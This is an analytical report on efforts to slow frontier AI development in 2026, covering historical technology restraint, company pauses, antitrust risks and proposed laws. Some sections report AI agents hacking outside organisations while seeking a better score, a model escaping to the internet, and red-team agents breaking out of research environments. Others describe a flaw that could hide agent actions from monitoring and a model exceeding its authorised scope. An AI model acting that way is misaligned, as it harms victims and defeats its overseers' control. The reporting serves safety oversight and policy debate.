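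Norms of restraint can be fragile. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

AI Impacts thinks the best reason to doubt its cases is that nobody knows who would have collected the gains from the restrained technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for. A vaccine maker might have earned little extra by finishing a month sooner. AI companies can charge directly for what they build, so they are probably more tempted to proceed, even where the benefit to society is similar.

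The group's choice of cases also limits its conclusions, because it looked for technologies that people resisted. Such a search will find successes, but it cannot show how often restraint fails. Failures are easy to find elsewhere. For example, governments have mostly been unable to agree on limits for armed drones, cyber weapons or anti-satellite weapons, whose civilian counterparts look similar and have many uses.

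The seven cases in the table also can't settle which conditions matter most. Cheap substitutes, few producers, visible violations and low military value can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the cases cover fewer than half of them. The cases aren't independent either, because the people who wrote later agreements had studied earlier ones. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic period as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result, and recommend studying how people made decisions instead of relying on the outcome.

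### How AI and robots compare

The Montreal Protocol had all four advantages. Countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no cheap substitute for the bomb's military value, but bomb tests were hard to hide and few countries could easily produce the material. Asilomar and the limits on human cloning succeeded in cases where almost nobody stood to lose much money.

AI training clearly shares one of these advantages, because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. More advanced models have only a partial substitute. Under most proposals, customers could keep using today's models, but investors have paid for better ones.

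How developers arrange their work partly determines whether violations are visible. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but their space programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections to distinguish missiles from space rockets, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, both countries kept missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and they could agree on limits without inspectors. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine, so it would help to keep large training runs in separate buildings.

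Military value is the biggest obstacle to restraining AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. They also point out that Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, and that governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

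Robots look easier to limit in some ways. Human workers are the obvious substitute, and although they cost more, they are already available. Robots on a street are also easy to see, which helps the places that already restrict delivery robots and driverless vehicles. However, many robots are likely to work inside factories, a limit on their motors and batteries would also affect cars and other machines, and armies want robots too.

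A limit on robots could also still work despite more cheating than a limit on AI could. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear power stations seem about twice as risky as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A city that allows 1,000 robots and fails to notice another 50 has still prevented most of the effect it feared. If one secret AI project could cause a catastrophe, a limit on AI that worked as well as the limits on nuclear power would not be enough.

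Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition cut construction from about 1970, leaving companies fewer chances to learn. A deployment cap could have the same effect on robots, whose makers need large orders to bring down costs and experience in real workplaces to improve reliability. AI Impacts is much less sure that limiting deployment would slow AI development, because a company might develop a dangerous system while releasing very little to the public.

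None of these earlier technologies sped up its own development. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and almost 25 between the first atomic test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If AI systems did most of the research on their successors, a comparable delay would be much more harmful, and a secret project could pull ahead faster than a secret bomb factory. The biologists of 1974 moved more quickly, calling for a pause about a year after the first gene-cloning experiments. But they only had to persuade a small profession, and nobody had yet built a company on the results.

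## What companies have done to slow themselves

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer announced a pause. Seven weeks later, Google said it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. The letter called on governments to step in if the companies refused, but it gave no company any assurance that the others would stop too.

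That September, Anthropic made a narrower promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. A rewritten policy without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could still choose to give up a lead by pausing, but it no longer promised to pause if that would put it behind. The race models help explain the change, but rivals can't rely on a pledge that the company can withdraw at will.

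In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The companies announced their own pauses only after their AI agents had attacked other organisations.

### Pauses after the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents took part. Other companies had similar but less severe incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three organisations that Anthropic's Claude hacked, another company that Meta's Muse hacked, and three that Google's Gemini accessed in May. Google disclosed its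 case in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

These agents do not seem to have had a long-term plan. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that studied the Hugging Face attack, thought OpenAI's agents were seeking a better score. Anthropic said one of its models kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating if cheating gets the result.

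The *Pacing the Frontier* staff statement followed these incidents. It had over 1,100 signatures by the afternoon it appeared, according to The AI Daily Brief. Signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The companies could easily support the statement because it called for the means to slow down later and did not commit anyone to slow down immediately. Some people in the industry nevertheless credited it with the pauses the two companies soon announced.

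| Restraint and length | What stopped | Trigger | Who could check | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack; signs that the next model could be dangerous in cyberattacks | OpenAI | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| Anthropic, summer: several weeks | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Incidents during its own tests | Anthropic, with a METR review to follow | Other training, products |
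| OpenAI, September: 11 days | Training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from a training run | OpenAI | Security tests, products |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra: no end date | Public release planned for October | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Anyone, because the release was public | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November: at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Precaution | Anthropic and perhaps its embedded evaluators | Smaller research projects, products |
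| Anthropic, from November: 14 days per model | Use of a new advanced model to build its successors | Precaution | Anthropic and perhaps its embedded evaluators | Research with older models |

OpenAI's August pause left most of its work unaffected, and the company told newsletter readers that it was not a pause on all research, training or products. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while researchers tried smaller ones (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The largest run restarted on 28 August, and six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped prompt the pause.

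OpenAI made a longer-lasting change to how it supervises its research. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and refer suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers. This continuing expense is better evidence of commitment than a two-week pause.

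Anthropic said the same week that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. It may therefore have already paused training when it said it didn't need to slow down, and outsiders had no way to know. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these temporary changes were a good first step but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also wanted companies to use the time for serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

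OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause is now over, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

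During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. Engineers can repair and test many specific faults in 11 days, but that is far too short to work out how to train models not to try to escape.

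On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A missed release is visible to customers, unlike a pause in training. But a company can still use a withheld model for research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

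All these pauses were short given the pace of development. At Epoch's trend of 14 index points a year, OpenAI would have lost about one point in total during its pauses of two weeks and 11 days if all progress had stopped. The actual loss was probably smaller because much of the research continued.

### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published a plan for slowing down before anything went wrong. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. He proposed three steps:

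1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match it. Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a company is keeping its promises, though they do not slow anything themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators invited by an AI company can be asked to leave.

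In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. A speed limit would require outside figures like this. But thezvi complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. He also warns that risk reports and outside tests achieve little if nobody has the power to act on a bad result.

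The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended part of this approach to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei says it advocates steps similar to using embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own rules, but could not hold it to an agreed pace of development because the accord doesn't set one.

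### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

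Anthropic's delay applies to one large training run. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help develop its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Researchers can use the old model in the meantime, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If research goes 20 percent faster with the new model than with the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so researchers lose a little over two days. The table shows the loss for larger improvements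 and longer waits.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period is a good way to slow development because it slows a company little when models improve gradually and more when one makes a big jump, which is when researchers most need time to examine it. But two weeks is a short time to find a hidden problem. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and that attack had a victim who reported it. A model that behaves well until it has more freedom could easily pass a 14-day examination. Anthropic also decides for itself which models are advanced enough for the rule to apply.

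On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that it thinks every frontier company should make the same commitment. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and OpenAI would measure these thresholds partly by perplexity. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved and as people became more capable.

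OpenAI did not commit to a new pause in the statement. It said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. The article contrasts this agreement among companies with Amodei's proposal for a law. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because in September OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules while promising to work on industry standards "with or without government support".

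### What rivals released during the pauses

Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI paused. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). By then Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had shared the lead earlier that month with a score of 53.

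OpenAI's rivals had trained these models before its September pause began, so the pause did not cause OpenAI to fall behind on that index. Any effect of the pause on OpenAI would probably appear in models it released later. The releases do show that no other company waited for OpenAI. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. It announced two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, in the month when it had originally planned to start pretraining their successor.

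Amodei would answer that pacing never meant halting releases, and that a company can safely sell an older model while taking longer to develop the next one. This is reasonable, but it makes voluntary restraint hard to judge from outside, because customers who see a new model every few weeks cannot tell whether the company is developing more slowly than it could.

The companies also disagree about whether to slow down. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, publicly supported Amodei's September proposals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

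### Whether a slowdown serves the companies' interests

Critics suspect that calls for pacing serve the companies' business interests. A company that warns its product could take over the internet is also advertising how powerful the product is. Leading companies can afford auditors and elaborate monitoring more easily than new competitors, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less on racing one another while keeping their positions. Amodei himself says coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The timing adds to the suspicion, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their summer pauses.

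Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, 11 days before announcing its six-week delay. The shares had briefly fallen below their offer price of $83, but Global News reports that they rose about 10 percent to $101.10 on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

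The companies have also made real sacrifices. OpenAI gave up a planned release and pays for its extra monitoring, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. But these measures protect the companies too. A developer whose agents hack other businesses faces lawsuits, angry customers and the theft of its own models, so it would have good reason to fix its security even if it didn't care about the wider danger.

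A better test of motive is what a company gives up when its rivals give up nothing. By that test, the record is modest. The longest delay with a stated length is six weeks, and Anthropic set itself a waiting period of 14 days, though it wants 60 or 90 days for everybody. That gap is consistent with insincerity, but also with the race models, in which even a sincere company holds back less when it acts alone, so the gap is better evidence about competition than about Amodei's honesty.

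Commercial interest can also bias the case for going faster. Pachocki, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is credible, since models now find software flaws that human engineers missed, but it also justifies what an AI company would want to do anyway. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and developers trying to catch up have their own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

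A company's motives matter a good deal for voluntary measures, because the company decides when a pause starts, what it covers and when the safeguards are good enough to end it. They matter less for a rule that applies to every company and that outsiders can check.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly and thereby made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it.

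When the Associated Press reported the case the next day, the companies had not yet responded, and the plaintiffs still needed a judge to certify the class before they could represent other subscribers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company that acts alone, so it does not prohibit OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's 14-day rule if each company made its own decision. An agreement does not have to be written or secret, and a court can infer one from what competitors say and do. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not merely that competitors behaved alike.

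The public endorsements look like weak evidence of a deal. Nobody named a pace, a limit or a penalty, and Anthropic and Google both announced new frontier models within three weeks. The plaintiffs would also have to show what better product they would have received without a deal. Their most useful evidence may be Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. But he was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which companies can do without agreeing to slow down.

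If the companies agreed on a pace, the danger of AI might not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not overrule that choice by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI companies could still argue that a particular safety standard improves competition, for example by helping customers compare products, but it would be much harder to argue this for a limit on how capable the products may be.

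In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. The carmakers had allegedly slowed a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would say they were slowing one that threatens it. After the engineers' case, that difference might matter more to a prosecutor deciding whether to sue than to a judge.

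An executive who publicly offers to slow down if rivals follow risks an antitrust case, even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive signaled on a call with investors that he would end a price war if his main competitor did the same. The FTC treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, under a law that does not require an agreement, and Valassis settled. It is safer to announce a decision that doesn't depend on what rivals do.

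Sharing safety information restricts competition less than agreeing to limit capabilities. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped, both can repair their systems and still compete as hard as before, whereas an agreement to train no model above a certain capability limits what customers pay for. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and has little to do with prices or business plans.

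Among common safety standards, an agreement on how to test models probably carries less antitrust risk than an agreement on when to release them. OpenAI's capability thresholds would be riskier if companies enforced them jointly, because no developer could offer a better model until it had met a condition its competitors helped to set. Evaluators who work inside several companies also create a risk. If they told one company about another's training schedule, the companies could coordinate without speaking to each other.

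Amodei suggested that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department could reassure companies with a business-review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. A letter might be enough for meetings about incidents and testing, where the legal risk is already low. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue under antitrust law over an agreement on the pace of development, and could collect triple damages if they won.

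Informal approval from the White House would provide even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for their efforts to raise prices, even if government officials had known about and accepted those efforts. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord would not protect signatories that later agreed on a speed limit among themselves.

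Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that also blocked private lawsuits, as it did in 2015 for companies that shared certain technical information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI could let companies discuss the pace of development under government supervision, and might require them to publish their agreements to prevent price fixing. The president can already use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for actions they take under a government-approved voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly, and Trump has dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

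Companies can avoid most of this problem by asking the government to set the pace. US courts generally protect competitors that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. If Congress then imposed a waiting period, each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals.

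## What national and state laws do to the pace

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union lets officials refuse permission for a training run. Most of these laws make companies disclose what they are doing. Some officials can also inspect a model or take it off the market, and Texas has restricted electricity for new data centres.

| Type of power | Where it exists | Can it delay a training run? |
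|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | California, Illinois, and New York from January 2027 | No |
| Inspect or audit a model | EU AI Act | No |
| Block sale or access | EU AI Act; US Commerce Department | No, though it makes the finished model less valuable |
| Limit inputs | Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centres | Only if the run needs a site that has no connection yet |

### The laws in force

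California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

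SB 53 could slow a company indirectly, because a large developer has to follow its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to pause at some level of risk, breaking that promise would be illegal. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will give the state one document and follow another.

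New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker law without that ban. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation like the other two. Anthropic supported all three.

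California came closer to regulating training in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he ordered faster implementation of a different law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

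The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report incidents. The Commission can demand access to the model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

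But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. An American company could therefore train a model it could never sell in Europe and use it for research at home. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, goes a little further. Signatories promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves.

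In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices, so the postponement makes little difference to frontier training.

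The US government has blocked access to models without a dedicated AI law. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not specify the concern. Anthropic could still train new models under the order.

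Of all these measures, only Texas's pause on grid approvals could delay a training run, and a developer can avoid it by using data centres that already have power, generating its own electricity or building in another state. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a stronger measure, a bill to stop the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill went to the commerce committee. It would prevent developers from building in another state, but they could still use existing chips, and 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day.

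### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would regulate development itself. Its definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would have banned AGI as well. Their press release introducing the bill on 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only equals skilled humans would now seem to fall outside the permanent ban.

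The bill also bans any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Both definitions would be hard to apply. It's unclear from the summaries whether "human performance" means that of an average person or an expert, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Severe penalties might partly make up for this vagueness, because an executive who risks prison has a reason to avoid building anything close to what the bill bans.

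Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as having to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The pause in Sanders's proposal would slow development sooner than its ban on superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that many. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

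Staffing a new agency can take years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and the Senate took another two years to confirm its first director. The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that was struggling to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

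The same deadline applies to a more moderate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers could not release a model without taking part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

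### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would leave training legal but put it under supervision. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, summarises its five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
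2. The government, or testers it licenses, examines frontier models and can block their release or further training.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each frontier company.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. An agency blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Together, the second and fifth parts would come close to requiring a licence to train a model, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. This goes well beyond Amodei's position in June, when he wanted the government to treat AI models like aircraft and block the release of unsafe ones. He now wants it to be able to stop a company from training a model it might never release.

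The fifth part is also the least developed. Nobody has agreed on the thresholds or on how much safety is enough to pass one, and a cautious agency could turn this rule into an indefinite pause. The waiting period in the fourth part is much more precise, so its effect is easier to estimate.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

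Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days and does no work on the next one during the wait. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days, which reduces the pace by 33 percent. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days and reduces the pace by 43 percent. The nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggests would reduce it by 69 percent.

Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days therefore adds only *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days to the cycle.

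| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Cycle with a 60-day wait | Fall in pace | Cycle with a 90-day wait | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 130 days | 8% | 135 days | 11% |
| 2 times | 150 days | 20% | 165 days | 27% |
| 5 times | 168 days | 29% | 192 days | 38% |
| No work during the wait | 180 days | 33% | 210 days | 43% |

The effect could be even smaller if researchers have already designed the next training run and are waiting for chips to finish it, because the newest model could not have helped them much. A company that produces models frequently would also lose only the advantage of its latest ones, since its researchers could still use whatever was newest 60 days earlier.

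The law would also have to define "significantly more capable". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so regulators would need to measure the total improvement since the last model that completed a wait. They would also have to stop one company from using a rival's new model for research while the rival was still waiting.

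A waiting period would slow the pace by a larger percentage if AI did most of the research. Suppose automation shortened the natural cycle from 120 days to 30. If a company could do no useful work during the wait, a 60-day period would reduce the pace by 67 percent and a 90-day period by 75 percent. If each model also depended on the one before it, the company could produce at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast its AI worked.

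This supports Amodei's claim that a waiting period could prevent a runaway acceleration. But Yoon of CivAI is right that it would still let progress speed up considerably from today's pace. A company could produce more generations a year than it does now, and each might be a bigger improvement. The wait alone doesn't make a model safe. An agency could extend it, but only if the tests revealed a problem and the agency was willing to act.

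### Objections to regulation

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In June 2026, after leaving that post, he mocked AI companies that warn of disaster and "then race ahead anyway", according to *What's Happening Now*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a similar objection to Amodei's latest proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

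Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to critics' arguments. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock likes Amodei's principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He suggests writing a strong bill based on them and seeing whether the company supports it.

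The objection is stronger against charters and audits, which do favour large companies, than against a waiting period. A waiting period holds back the leaders most, because a company behind the frontier can keep working while the leaders wait. An incumbent trying to protect its position would probably not choose one, although it might accept one in exchange for weaker rules elsewhere.

A law's burden on small developers depends on its compute threshold. An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed would take about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs less than $6 million, so the Sanders–Casar pause could affect a well-funded start-up. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much, and the law's revenue test exempts small companies from its main duties. These costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would cover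 more small companies each year unless legislators raised it.

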